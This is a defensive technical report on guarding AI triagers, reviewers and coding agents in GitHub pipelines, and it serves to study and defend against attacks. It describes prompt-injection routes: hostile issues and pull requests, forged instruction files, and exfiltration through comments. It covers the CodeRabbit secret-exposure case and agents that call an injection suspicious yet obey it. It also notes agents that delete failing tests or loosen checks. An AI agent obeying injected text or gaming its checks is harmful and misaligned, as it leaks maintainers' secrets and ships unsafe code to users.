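# Security guardrails for AI tools acting in automated software development pipelines

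## AI tools in software pipelines and what can go wrong

A software pipeline is a series of automated steps that build, test, review, release and deploy a program whenever something happens in the repository that holds its code. Engineers also call it CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery. These steps were traditionally fixed scripts, but developers now add AI tools that sort incoming bug reports, comment on proposed changes and write code, often with nobody watching. The tools read text that strangers can write, and they often run in environments that hold credentials for changing or publishing the product. Security guardrails are controls that limit what these tools can read, change and send out.

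Projects define each automation, or workflow, in a file, so counting the files that mention an AI tool gives a rough idea of its use. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 search of the code-hosting platform GitHub that found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that refer to Google's Gemini CLI Action. A project with three such files counts three times, and a file that has not run for a year still counts. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) started from a list of about a thousand AI-assisted components and collected 13,392 workflows that use them, in 10,792 repositories. There are about 1.2 workflows per repository, so the number of projects is probably not far below the number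 of files. Neither paper's counts measure how often the workflows run.

### From pull request to release

Most of the published evidence concerns GitHub, so its vocabulary is the useful one to learn. Other platforms have equivalents.

A repository holds a project's files and their history. The maintainers keep the current official version on its default branch. Outside contributors cannot write to that branch, so they copy the repository into their own accounts (a fork), edit the copy and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge their edits into the original. Opening a pull request, filing an issue (a bug report or feature request) and posting a comment are all events. An event that starts a workflow is called that workflow's trigger.

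GitHub defines a workflow as one or more jobs, each made of steps. A step either runs a script or calls an "action", a reusable component that someone else may have written. The machine that executes a job is called a runner. GitHub supplies a fresh virtual machine for each job, though an organization can host its own runners. Steps in the same job share a runner, so later steps can access whatever earlier ones leave on the disk. Separate jobs normally run on separate machines, so putting a risky task and a powerful credential in different jobs isolates them better than putting them in different steps of the same job.

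Those credentials are mainly workflow tokens and secrets. GitHub creates a workflow token at the start of every job so that the job can read or change the repository. The token works only for that repository and expires when the job finishes, or after six hours at most on a machine that GitHub hosts. Secrets are credentials that the maintainers store, such as a key for calling a paid AI model or the password for a package registry. A thief can use a stolen workflow token for hours at most, but can use a long-lived registry password until somebody revokes it.

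The trigger determines how much of this a job receives, and two triggers with confusingly similar names treat a pull request from a fork in opposite ways. The comparison below draws on GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, and its row on approval draws on *pull_request vs pull_request_target in GitHub Actions*, a guide from RunsOn, a company that sells runners.

| For a pull request from a fork | `pull_request` | `pull_request_target` |
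|---|---|---|
| Source of the workflow file | A trial merge that includes the stranger's edits | The project's default branch |
| Workflow token | Read-only | Can read and write |
| Other secrets | None | Repository and organization secrets |
| First-time contributor | Waits for a maintainer's approval by default | Starts at once |

With the `pull_request` trigger, a stranger who opens a pull request can rewrite the workflow, so GitHub gives the job very little sensitive access. The `pull_request_target` trigger runs the project's own version of the workflow, so GitHub gives the job more access. A stranger can exploit that access if the workflow's author has the job fetch and run the pull request's code. GitHub calls this mistake a "pwn request" and blames it for multiple supply-chain compromises.

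AI reviewers give maintainers a reason to use the riskier trigger, `pull_request_target`. The reviewer needs a key for its model, which is stored as a secret, and a fork's pull request gets no secrets under `pull_request`. Isbarov and colleagues had to switch Google's workflow to `pull_request_target` for this reason, and they regard it as the natural setting for a project that wants fully automated review of outside contributions. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announces a default block on the trigger in public repositories, which maintainers can lift by writing an explicit policy. The block doesn't cover private repositories or other triggers that can carry secrets, such as a new comment on an issue. Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026) quotes a warning from two security developers at the Python Software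 Foundation that "a handful" of triggers let a stranger start a workflow that may have access to secrets.

If the tests pass and a maintainer approves the change, she merges it into the default branch. Later, a release workflow builds a package from that branch and publishes it to a registry. A malicious change that gets this far reaches every project that downloads and runs the package.

However, a stranger's code usually runs before it is merged. GitHub points out that installing dependencies, building and testing can all execute code from the pull request, and so can configuration files. Each of these is an execution point, a moment when code or instructions from a proposed change first take effect.

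### The three common tools and how they work

An issue triager reads and labels each new issue, and may post a reply. A pull request reviewer reads the proposed edits, comments on them and, in some set-ups, approves or rejects them. A code-writing agent takes a task, edits files, runs commands and opens a pull request.

GitHub's Copilot coding agent is an example of the last kind. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the agent has scanned its own code for vulnerabilities, checked new dependencies against a database of known problems and looked for exposed credentials before handing over its work. If a check finds something, the agent attempts a repair and reports it in the pull request summary. People still have to read the result, and that is becoming a bottleneck. In a survey of 200 senior security and technology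 leaders by ArmorCode, a security vendor, 40% picked the volume of AI-written code awaiting human review as their top software security challenge.

A maintainer can tell little from the label "AI-assisted" about what a component can do. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 actions gathered from GitHub's marketplace category of that name and from keyword searches. Only 160 were agents, which could, for example, edit files, run commands or post comments. Another 572 mostly sent text to a language model and returned text, and 301 used no language model. The difference matters because a component that only returns text cannot do damage itself, although a later step may act on that text.

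An agent, as Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* puts it, is a model plus a harness. The model only generates text. The harness is the ordinary software around it, which turns that text into commands, file reads and network requests, and which also holds the permissions and the approval rules. All three tools share this build, and a run goes roughly like this:

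1. The harness assembles a prompt from the maintainers' instructions and from material in the repository, such as the text of an issue or the edits in a pull request.
2. The model produces text, which may include a request for a tool call, for example to open a file or run the tests.
3. The harness compares the request with its rules, carries it out if they permit it, and adds the result to the prompt. The model then continues from there, often many times over.
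4. The harness passes the final output on to a public comment, a file or a later job.

The material in the first step includes an instruction file, named CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md depending on the product, that tells the agent how to behave in a given repository. The harness loads this file as trusted guidance. If the runner has fetched a stranger's version of the repository, the stranger may have written the instruction file too. Isbarov and colleagues confirmed this weakness in live workflows.

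The step that acts on a model's answer deserves as much attention as the step that gives the model its input. Wang and colleagues describe a simplified version of an issue labeller from OpenAI's Codex repository. When somebody opens an issue, a first job places its title and body below the maintainers' instructions and asks the model to choose labels. The job outputs the model's answer, and a second job, which uses no AI, runs a script that reads the answer and applies the labels. The person who wrote the issue can therefore influence the outcome both through what the model reads and through what the script does with the model's answer.

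Elad Meged, a security engineer who builds AI agents for automated penetration testing at Novee Security, reached a similar view after attacking the default configurations that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran on their own repositories. He told Help Net Security that the actual faults lay in the harness, and that the hostile text was only the delivery mechanism. The harness might approve a command because it looked harmless, then publish the command's output by default. Each decision is defensible alone, but together they exposed secrets. Meged has a professional interest in such findings, but the vendors' responses support him. Anthropic paid him bounties over several rounds, and Google's advisory carries the highest possible severity score.

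### Prompt injection

The hostile text in these cases is a prompt injection, a term coined by the programmer Simon Willison for text in material the agent reads that makes it follow an outsider's instructions. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) traces the problem to how language models take input. The maintainers' instructions and the stranger's bug report reach the model as a single sequence of text, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. Nobody can simply switch off the model's ability to follow instructions in text, because that ability is also what makes it useful.

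Willison named the attack after SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website types part of a database command into a field such as a search box and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterized query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database treats the text only as data. Language models have no equally dependable way to separate instructions from data. They have become harder to attack this way since Willison wrote in June 2025, and Isbarov and colleagues describe the leading models as increasingly resistant to instructions in a pull request's description. This resistance makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not rule it out.

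Prompt injection harms whoever runs the agent, because it lets an outsider use the agent's access. People often confuse it with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce something its vendor forbids, which mostly embarrasses the vendor.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for when that access becomes dangerous. An agent is exposed to theft if it combines three things:

- access to private data
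- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally

An outsider can steal data through an AI agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content that the outsider can use to steer it, and has a channel for sending data out. Willison's example from software development is a connector that let AI agents work with GitHub. It could read public issues, which anybody can file, read private repositories, and open pull requests that made private data public. Willison notes that vendors who fixed flaws of this kind usually did so by blocking the outbound channel.

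An AI tool in a pipeline tends to meet all three conditions without anyone planning it. Issues and pull requests supply the untrusted content, and the workflow token and secrets are private data. The third condition, a way to send data out, is easy to overlook because an AI reviewer that posts public comments can leak data through them without connecting to an attacker's server.

Willison's test covers only theft. Isbarov and colleagues overstate the case when they call the combination it checks for the precondition for prompt injection attacks. Some of their own attacks only persuade a reviewer to pass a flawed change, and nothing secret leaves the runner. An agent with a writable token could also damage the code without sending data anywhere. A tool that fails the test needs fixing, but passing doesn't make a tool safe, because it can still make or approve harmful changes.

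### Who or what causes the harm

The most familiar source is a malicious contributor. *GitHubに広範なサプライチェーン攻撃 500以上の不正PRで認証情報取得に成功した例も* (三木, 2026) describes a campaign that began in March 2026, in which an attacker sent more than 500 hostile pull requests from six accounts, over 475 of them within 26 hours. The campaign targeted projects that used `pull_request_target`, where a stranger's code could run with access to secrets and without approval. It did not target AI tools. Most of the attacked projects had restricted the trigger's permissions or taken similar precautions, and were not harmed. The security company Wiz put the success rate below 10%, which still allows for up to about 50 successes. Wiz also believes the attacker used AI to adapt the attempts to hundreds of different projects, so being obscure may not protect a project from attack.

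Screening contributors doesn't protect a pipeline from compromised dependencies, because the attacker doesn't have to contribute to the project. The attacker takes over a package that the project already uses or is about to adopt, and the pipeline runs the attacker's code when it installs the package. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* describes a May 2026 attack through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, that targeted developers' credentials, including GitHub tokens and API keys. The attack could not have stolen credentials from an installation step that had no access to them. Attackers can also reach an AI tool through the comments in third-party code, which Isbarov and colleagues count among the untrusted text that an agent reads.

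The remaining source of risk is the agent itself, which can overstep its task without anyone prompting it to. Asked to make a failing test pass, it might delete the test, loosen a setting in a workflow file or fetch an unknown package that seems to solve the problem. A filter that looks for malicious text would not catch this, because no attacker has supplied any. The damage an agent can do depends on what it can access. GitLab warns that an agent able to contact any address or write anywhere on the disk can leak source code and tokens or pull in a malicious package. This is true whether or not an outsider steered the agent.

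These sources can also combine. Wang and colleagues cite the case of the coding tool Cline, in which an injected issue started a chain of events that ended with the unauthorized publication of a package.

### An invented example

The maintainers of a hypothetical public code library receive 40 pull requests from outsiders and 100 new issues in a typical week. They run all three tools. The triager labels every issue, the reviewer comments on every pull request, and the code-writing agent works on issues that a maintainer assigns to it. Once a week, a release workflow uses a registry credential to publish the default branch as a package.

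At that rate, strangers submit 140 pieces of text a week, or about 7,300 a year, not counting comments. If one in a thousand were hostile, the tools would be exposed to about seven attacks a year. If the maintainers read everything before the tools did, they would lose most of the time the tools save.

The three tools need different permissions. The triager reads the most text from strangers but only has to choose labels. The reviewer must read strangers' code but doesn't need to run it. The code-writing agent must edit files and run commands, and a stranger may have written the issue that a maintainer assigns to it. The release workflow contains no AI and reads no issues, but it holds the most valuable credential and publishes whatever is on the default branch at the end of the week.

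## Detecting a malicious change and stopping it from running

Detection means judging that a change or an action is malicious, while prevention means making an action impossible on a given path, whether or not anyone judges it malicious. An AI reviewer detects an attack when it comments that a new test sends credentials to an unknown server. The comment does not stop a test that is already running, though a maintainer who installs an AI reviewer may believe it provides both detection and prevention. Running the test in a job that holds no credentials prevents the theft, even if nobody reads the test.

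### The order in which a change takes effect

Whether a verdict helps depends mostly on when it arrives. A change can execute at eight points on its way to users, and several of them come within minutes of a contributor opening a pull request. The table is based on the assumption that the AI review and the tests start together, as they do when the same event triggers both.

| Execution point | When the reviewer's verdict normally arrives | Control that can stop or contain it |
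|---|---|---|
| The harness loads instruction files | After, and the files can influence the verdict | Load these files only from the default branch |
| Dependencies run install scripts | After | Block install scripts |
| Linters and builds read the change's configuration | After | Approval before the workflow starts; a sandbox without secrets |
| Tests run | After | Approval before the workflow starts; a sandbox without secrets |
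| The agent runs its own commands | After, at the end of the same run | Harness permissions; a sandbox with an egress allowlist |
| The change merges | Before, if the merge waits for it | Required checks and reviews |
| The release job runs | Before | An approval gate on the release |
| Users install the package | Before | Approval of each new version; a delay before adopting it |

Package installation is a good point at which to stop malicious code from running. Many JavaScript packages include install scripts, which run automatically during installation. An attacker who takes over a package can use one to steal credentials before anyone uses the package's ordinary code. Stephane Robert's blog lists a June 2026 attack of this kind that involved 57 packages from the Mastra project and more than 286 malicious versions. The npm installer stopped running dependencies' install scripts by default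 in version 12, which GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July. A project that needs some of these scripts can list the ones it trusts.

This defense works even if nobody recognizes an attack. However, the list of trusted scripts is in `package.json`, which a pull request can edit. An outsider's pull request could therefore add both a dependency and permission for its install script, and a job that installs from that version of the repository would run the script. Maintainers can close this gap by switching off all install scripts in jobs that handle outside pull requests.

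GitHub (2021) introduced an approval step for first-time contributors' workflows, which comes before any tests run. It does not protect against someone who has contributed before unless the maintainers tighten the setting. According to GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks*, maintainers control the setting for a repository or a whole organization, not in a workflow file. Keeping it out of the workflow file matters because, under the `pull_request` trigger, an attacker could delete a rule in that file that made the tests wait for the AI reviewer.

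Workflows that use `pull_request_target` start without this approval. GitHub added a different control for them in June 2026. Its standard component for fetching code now refuses to fetch a fork's code under commonly exploited triggers unless the maintainers opt out.

### Advisory and blocking checks

GitHub shows the results of automated checks beside each pull request. An advisory check only reports its result and leaves any action to people, while a blocking check prevents the next step until the check passes.

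Anthropic's hosted reviewer is advisory by design. According to the company's *Code Review*, a review takes 20 minutes on average and the check always ends with a "neutral" result, so it never stops a merge, even if the reviewer finds a serious bug, crashes or runs out of time.

Suppose a stranger opens a pull request in the hypothetical library at 10:00, with credential-stealing code hidden in a test. The tests and the review start immediately, and the tests finish at 10:04. At 10:20 the reviewer posts an accurate warning. The maintainers can still refuse the merge, which protects the release and everyone who would have installed it. But the code ran at least 16 minutes before the warning, and if the test job had access to a registry password, the attacker now has it. In that case, the maintainers need to revoke the password as well as close the pull request.

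Maintainers can mark a check as required for a branch, and GitHub then blocks a change from being merged until the check passes. A required check can still provide less protection than it appears to. The details below come from GitHub's *About protected branches* and, for skipped jobs, its *Status checks*.

- A neutral result counts as a pass. If the maintainers make Anthropic's check required, the merge waits for the review to finish and then goes ahead whatever the reviewer found. To block on its findings, they have to add a step that reads the number of serious findings and fails if there are any.
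- A job that GitHub skips reports success. A security scan that runs only under certain conditions therefore passes every pull request that doesn't meet them.
- Any person or integration with write access can set the result of any check, which could include an agent with a writable token. Maintainers can restrict a check to results from one named app, but this helps only if the agent doesn't act through the same app.
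- Administrators can bypass the requirement unless the maintainers switch that exemption off.

Required checks of this kind hold only the merge. They do nothing to delay the tests.

A blocking check can also come earlier. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes one in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents in pipelines. The agent has read-only permissions and records the changes it wants to make, and an AI detector examines them before a separate job applies any. If the detector reports a threat or crashes, that job doesn't run. Blocking after a crash is known as failing closed. Anthropic's reviewer fails open, meaning a crash doesn't block the merge. Failing closed is safer, but an outage at the model's vendor would then stop the agent's work. The detector starts after the agent has finished, so it can't undo anything the agent's commands have already done on the runner.

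GitHub's merge queue, which tests approved changes together before merging them, also fails closed. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, the queue treats a required check as failed if it hasn't reported a result by a set deadline.

GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announces that administrators can let Copilot, GitHub's AI reviewer, submit approvals that count toward the number a repository requires. The option is off by default, and Copilot's assessment is only advisory while it stays off. Administrators can limit the option to certain file paths, and new commits cancel an approval. If a repository requires only one approval, however, enabling the option could let a change merge without any other reviewer having read it. Missing an attack is then more serious, because Copilot's mistaken approval also satisfies the review requirement.

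### The CodeRabbit flaw

Many AI reviewers run conventional analysis tools in addition to reading code and writing comments. Some of these tools execute code from the change, so a reviewer can end up running an attacker's program. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes such a case in detail. CodeRabbit is a hosted AI reviewer whose vendor claimed it covered a million repositories. Amiet's employer, the security company Kudelski Security, reported the flaw in January 2025 and published it that August.

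CodeRabbit supported dozens of tools that look for errors in code, including RuboCop, a linter that checks Ruby code for mistakes and poor style. CodeRabbit ran RuboCop with whichever configuration file it found in the repository under review. That file can make RuboCop load additional code, which legitimate projects use to add their own checks. RuboCop therefore executed code from the change it was inspecting.

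Amiet signed up for a free trial, connected a private repository of his own and opened a pull request there, so he didn't need access to anyone else's project. His code ran on a CodeRabbit production server and copied its environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. The variables included keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the address and password of CodeRabbit's database, and the private key of its GitHub app.

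The private key was the most dangerous of these. An attacker could have used it to issue access tokens for any repository, public or private, whose owner had given the app access, and then read the code, changed it or replaced the files that users download. Each token lasts ten minutes at most, but whoever holds the key can keep making new ones. Amiet says the key gave access to a million repositories. The true number was probably lower, because his figure comes from CodeRabbit's website and, as he notes, likely includes repositories on GitLab and other platforms. He counted more than 80,000 installations of the GitHub app, each covering at least one repository.

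CodeRabbit's AI also reviewed the malicious pull request and posted a comment warning of a critical security risk. The warning was correct, but it didn't stop the code from running. Amiet explains that the AI didn't recognize that the code was running on CodeRabbit's own system. Recognizing this would have helped only if RuboCop had been held until the AI's review was complete.

CodeRabbit ran its tools in a sandbox that would have contained the attack, but RuboCop was outside it. CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) calls this an oversight. The company disabled RuboCop within an hour of the report, replaced the relevant credentials within three hours and moved RuboCop into the sandbox within 12. It also audited its other services, found none outside the sandbox, and added automated checks that stop engineers from deploying one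 there. These checks are the most valuable of the changes, because engineers previously had to remember to put each service in the sandbox. CodeRabbit reports no evidence of other unauthorized access, though this rests on its own investigation.

Amiet advises vendors to assume that hostile code will run rather than try to make each tool safe, because he thinks it would be close to impossible to rule out code execution across dozens of tools that keep changing. He recommends isolating the tools, passing them no environment variables, and limiting or cutting off their network access. A project that uses a hosted reviewer can't check most of this, but it can ask the vendor whether every tool runs in the sandbox.

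A single agent can also give a correct warning and still take the harmful action. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tests for this with an artificial pull request reviewer that can run commands and contact outside addresses. A comment on the pull request tells the agent to leak secrets, which its own instructions forbid. The experiment counts the runs in which the agent calls the comment suspicious but obeys it anyway. The paper rightly gives more weight to the agent's actions than to its text, because a model can write cautiously without having recognized an attack.

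### How detection and prevention fail

Detectors miss some attacks, and an attacker can usually try again. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it catches all of 20 attempts is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The same formula gives the other figures here:

| Detection rate | 1 attempt | 7 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
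|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 52% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 7% | 18% | 63% |

If one in a thousand of the hypothetical library's roughly 7,300 yearly issues and pull requests is hostile, it faces about seven attempted attacks a year. If a detector that catches 90% of attacks screens both issues and pull requests, the maintainers have slightly more than a 50% chance of missing at least one attack a year. A detector that catches 99% would be much better, but it wouldn't protect them from someone willing to try a hundred times.

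Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrations. An attacker who sends the same text 20 times may get the same verdict 20 times. When Isbarov and colleagues ran each of their attacks five times on GitHub, each attack's outcome was the same every time. Maintainers can also block an account after a failed attempt. But an attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula suggests, and a reviewer that posts its objections in public makes learning easier. Meged, the engineer who attacked the vendors' default configurations, told Help Net Security that each of Anthropic's patches showed him where to look next.

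A short test also cannot establish that a detector or a model is reliable. Isbarov and colleagues calculate that an attack that fails in all five attempts could still have a success rate as high as 43.4%.

Preventive controls don't weaken under repeated attempts. For example, a job without a registry password can never leak it. But these controls fail on paths that nobody listed, and they can fail there every time. Amiet's pull request would presumably have worked on every attempt until CodeRabbit disabled RuboCop.

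It is hard to list every way a malicious package can run code. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) shows that npm's ban on install scripts also had to cover several other execution paths. For example, npm automatically builds some packages that declare no install script, and that build can execute code. Even with all of these blocked, a malicious package can still act when the tests use it, so the test job shouldn't hold any secrets.

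Attackers can also take a less obvious path through the cache, where pipelines keep files between runs to save time. Different workflows can share these files. GitHub reports that attackers who broke into a workflow with few permissions used the cache to reach release workflows with valuable credentials. Even maintainers who carefully separated the two workflows could have left this connection open. In June 2026, GitHub responded by making the cache read-only for workflows with untrusted triggers.

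OpenAI's Codex has a similar weakness, according to Help Net Security. Its sandbox protects a list of file paths, but if stages share a workspace, a later stage can treat what an earlier one wrote there as trusted. Meged recommends tracing everything the agent can influence to the next stage that uses it with different permissions.

Both approaches also cause problems when there is no attack. Some popular packages need their install scripts, and an agent without a command line can't do tasks that require one. A blocking detector delays honest contributors when it flags their changes by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 2% of the library's 40 weekly pull requests, it would delay about four every five weeks. An advisory check avoids that delay, so it is a reasonable choice where other controls already limit the damage.

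### Judging a change that the rules permit

Preventive controls can't distinguish harmful changes from good ones among those they allow. A project that accepts outside contributions has to merge some of them, and a harmful one may not need any forbidden access.

One of the pull requests that Isbarov and colleagues tested added a security module to a web application. The module compared secret tokens using an ordinary equality test, which can stop at the first character that differs. An attacker who measures the response times may be able to work out a valid token piece by piece. The change contacts no outside server and uses no credentials, and it would run in a sandbox without breaking any rule. A reviewer has to understand the code to see that the change shouldn't be merged. In a comparison run, Claude flagged the faulty equality test.

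Claude missed the fault when the same pull request also contained an instruction file saying that a separate team reviewed such code. Restricting the reviewer to advisory comments would have kept it from merging the change, but its review would still have been wrong. Two of the nine models in the study, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted this attack. A preventive control is more dependable, because a harness that ignores instruction files from the pull request keeps the false instruction out of the model's input. The maintainers need both this control and a reviewer that can find the flaw.

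Detection also takes time, which projects can gain by delaying updates. Attackers who publish a malicious version of a package rely on projects installing it before anyone notices. Since July 2026 Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, has waited until a new version is at least three days old before proposing it. GitHub exempts security fixes so that they aren't held up. The delay works only if somebody examines the new version during those three days. Conspicuous malware may well be found in that time, but a flaw as subtle as the faulty token comparison could easily go unnoticed for much longer.

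## Mapping what can steer the tool and what it can reach

Preventive controls fail on paths that nobody listed, so anyone who puts an AI tool into a pipeline should start by listing the paths. The list has to include workflows that use no AI, because an attacker who steers a weak workflow may be able to reach a stronger one through it. For each workflow, the maintainers answer five questions:

1. Who can start it? The workflow file names the triggers. In a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue, while only people with write access can push to a branch.
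2. Which text reaches the model? This includes issues, comments and code, but also instruction files, plugins and anything the agent fetches while it runs. Branch names and commit messages are easy to forget, yet Wang and colleagues found 18 exploitable workflows in which such text was the way in.
3. Which tools and credentials does it have? A shell, file editing and web access are tools. The credentials are the workflow token, the key for the model and any other secrets in the job.
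4. Where does its output go? It may become a public comment, a label, a new branch or a value that a later script reads.
5. What does it share with other workflows? They may have a cache in common, pass each other artifacts (files that one workflow saves for another) or use the same workspace on a machine that nobody wipes between runs.

The fifth answer is the hardest to find because a workflow's file may not show what the workflow shares. GitHub advises maintainers to treat artifacts from other workflows as untrusted data, since their contents can come from a fork.

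After writing down the answers, the maintainers trace each piece of outside text until it reaches something that can change the repository, expose a secret or publish a package. They then decide where to block each path.

### Two routes from outside text to an action

Wang and colleagues wrote TaintAWI, a program that automates part of this tracing. It reads workflow files without running them, marks the fields that outsiders control and follows them through variables, scripts and jobs. It looks for two routes. In the first, which they call prompt-to-agent, outside text reaches an agent that has tools and may steer how the agent uses them. In the second, prompt-to-script, the text influences the model's answer and a later script acts on that answer.

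In the Codex issue labeller, an issue's author might steer the agent's own tools in the first job or determine which labels the script applies in the second. The maintainers had also set the agent's caller control to let anyone start it. A wrong label does little harm, but the same design could do a lot of harm if the script were more powerful.

Taking tools away from the agent closes only the first route. To close the second, the script has to check everything it receives from the model. In an official example workflow for Google's Gemini CLI Action, the script checked the labels it received from the model but not the issue number that came with them, so a hostile issue could have changed the labels on a different issue or pull request. More than 100 other workflows had adopted the example or a close variant before Google fixed it.

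GitHub's own template for summarizing new issues had a worse fault. It inserted the model's summary into a shell command, so the shell could execute part of the summary. GitHub corrected the template in February 2026 by passing the summary separately as data. But 93 of the workflows that TaintAWI flagged still used the old version, because correcting a template doesn't change existing copies.

To find out how common these routes are, Wang and colleagues first examined 1,033 actions. They used a language model to extract each action's inputs, outputs and caller controls from its documentation and settings, then checked 100 of the records by hand and agreed with 95.9% of the entries. Of the 1,033 actions, 453 accept a prompt, 371 return model output that later steps can use, and only 21 let maintainers control who can start them. Those 21 are less than 3% of the actions that use a language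 model.

They then ran TaintAWI on the workflows they had collected:

| Result | Workflows |
|---|---|
| Analyzed | 13,392 |
| Contained a risky flow | 881 |
| Had an effective guard | 362 |
| Reported as vulnerable | 519 |
| Confirmed as exploitable after manual review | 496 |

About 3.7% of the workflows were therefore exploitable, according to the researchers' own reading of each workflow and assuming that hostile text can steer the model. Maintainers had sent 26 responses when the paper appeared and had accepted or fixed 24 of the cases, so only a small part of the total has been independently confirmed. TaintAWI also misses some flaws. The researchers sampled 400 warnings that other scanners had raised and TaintAWI had not, and found that 13 were real.

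Only 56 of the 881 workflows with a risky flow had an effective guard of their own, such as a condition that admits only maintainers. A control built into the action protected 335, including 29 that also had an effective guard of their own, so most of the protection came from the people who wrote the actions. Wang and colleagues didn't count instructions such as "ignore prompt injection attempts" as guards, because the model reads them together with the text they are meant to defend against.

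Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which has a caller control, appears in 5,212 of the workflows and accounts for 13 of the confirmed cases. GitHub's ai-inference, which has none, appears in 795 and accounts for 393, or roughly one case for every two workflows. Some of this gap comes from people copying the faulty template, so it doesn't measure the effect of the caller control alone. Because ai-inference only returns text, it looks like the safer of the two, and maintainers who check only whether the AI has dangerous tools would miss most of the flaws in the study.

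A maintainer choosing a scanner should check whether it follows the model's output into later scripts. The four tools compared with TaintAWI don't, and none found more than 78 of the 496 cases. The comparison favors TaintAWI because all 496 are its own findings, but the other tools do have a gap in coverage.

### Choosing who can start the tool

Maintainers can restrict what enters an AI workflow in several ways, and each has a cost.

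| Choice | What it keeps out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Run on `pull_request` | Keeps secrets and a writable token away from forks | A reviewer that needs a secret model key can't review forks |
| Run on `pull_request_target`, without fetching the fork's code | The stranger's workflow edits and code | The job holds secrets, and the reviewer sees the change only as text |
| Skip pull requests from forks | All code from outsiders | Maintainers review outside contributions without the tool |
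| Admit only authors with write access | Requests from strangers | Most outside contributors get no help from the tool |
| Wait for a maintainer's label | Text that no maintainer has looked at | Somebody has to look at every item first |
| Load instruction files from the default branch | Instructions that a stranger wrote | New guidance takes effect only after a merge |

A public project that wants automatic reviews of outside code will probably end up with the second choice, so its maintainers need to know the current defaults for `pull_request_target`. According to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), GitHub takes the workflow file from the default branch as of December 8, 2025, whichever branch the pull request targets. Before that, an old branch could supply a workflow with a flaw that the maintainers had already fixed elsewhere.

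GitHub is due to start blocking this trigger by default in public repositories on December 2, 2026, a month later than it first planned. Until then, the rule only records which runs it would block, and maintainers can use those records to find AI reviewers that are about to stop working. Repositories that already have their own trigger policy will keep it.

GitHub's refusal to fetch a fork's code in privileged workflows also has gaps. GitHub (2026) released it in version 7 of the fetching component and planned to add it to older supported versions on July 16. Projects that lock the component to an exact version, a common security precaution, have to upgrade it themselves. The refusal doesn't cover scripts that fetch the code by other means. It also doesn't cover workflows that start from an issue comment, which matters for AI tools because some of them start when a person mentions them in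 a comment.

Maintainers can put an author check in the workflow file, the agent's caller control or the repository's settings. In June, GitHub (2026) added a repository setting called "actor rules", which can limit who starts workflows by username, role or app. By default, everyone with write access can start them. GitHub notes that a central policy overrides a mistake in any single workflow file, so the repository's settings are the strongest place for the check.

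An author check applies to the person who starts the run, who may not have written the text the model reads. If a maintainer asks an agent to fix a stranger's issue, the maintainer passes the check and the stranger's text still reaches the model. The map therefore needs separate entries for who can start a workflow and what the model reads.

Stolen accounts also pass author checks. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes a campaign that began on November 10, 2026, in which an attacker used stolen GitHub credentials to insert malicious code into workflows. The security company Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts that opened test pull requests in 61,764 repositories. More than 10,000 of those pull requests went to projects that the account holder didn't own but could access as a collaborator or member. The malicious code ran in over 1,800 repositories and sent out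 their secrets. A rule that trusts everyone with write access would have admitted an attacker using one of these accounts, though the campaign wasn't aimed at AI workflows in particular. According to TechRepublic, GitHub now holds some suspicious runs until an owner approves them, which may catch some attacks of this kind.

A maintainer's label is stricter because a person looks at each item before the model does, but it can still fail. If an AI triager can apply any label, it might apply the one that authorizes another agent, and a workflow that checks only for the label's presence would accept it. Maintainers should leave that label off the list of labels the triager can apply, and check who applied it. An issue's author may also edit the issue after a maintainer has labelled it, so the workflow should use the text as it stood when the maintainer applied the label, or require a new label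 after an edit.

Wang and colleagues recommend giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps text written by a stranger out of the maintainers' instructions. But the model still reads that text, so the issue stays on the map as an input. The fetch may also pick up a late edit.

### Which instruction file the harness loads

The map should also record which version of the instruction file the harness loads. Under `pull_request`, GitHub's standard checkout action fetches the trial merge, including any edits the pull request makes to the instruction file. Under `pull_request_target`, it fetches the default branch unless the workflow's author overrides this. So although `pull_request` protects secrets better, by default it leaves the instruction file more exposed to tampering.

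This problem can also occur without a fork, because a code-writing agent can edit the instruction file on a branch in the same repository and open a pull request from it. If the AI reviewer then loads the edited version, it will review the agent's work using rules the agent wrote.

The simplest solution is to run the harness in a copy of the default branch and give the reviewer the proposed edits as text. The reviewer then sees the changed lines but can't open or search the full changed files, so it may miss a fault that depends on code elsewhere in the change. Contributors who improve the instruction file also can't see the effect until their edits are merged.

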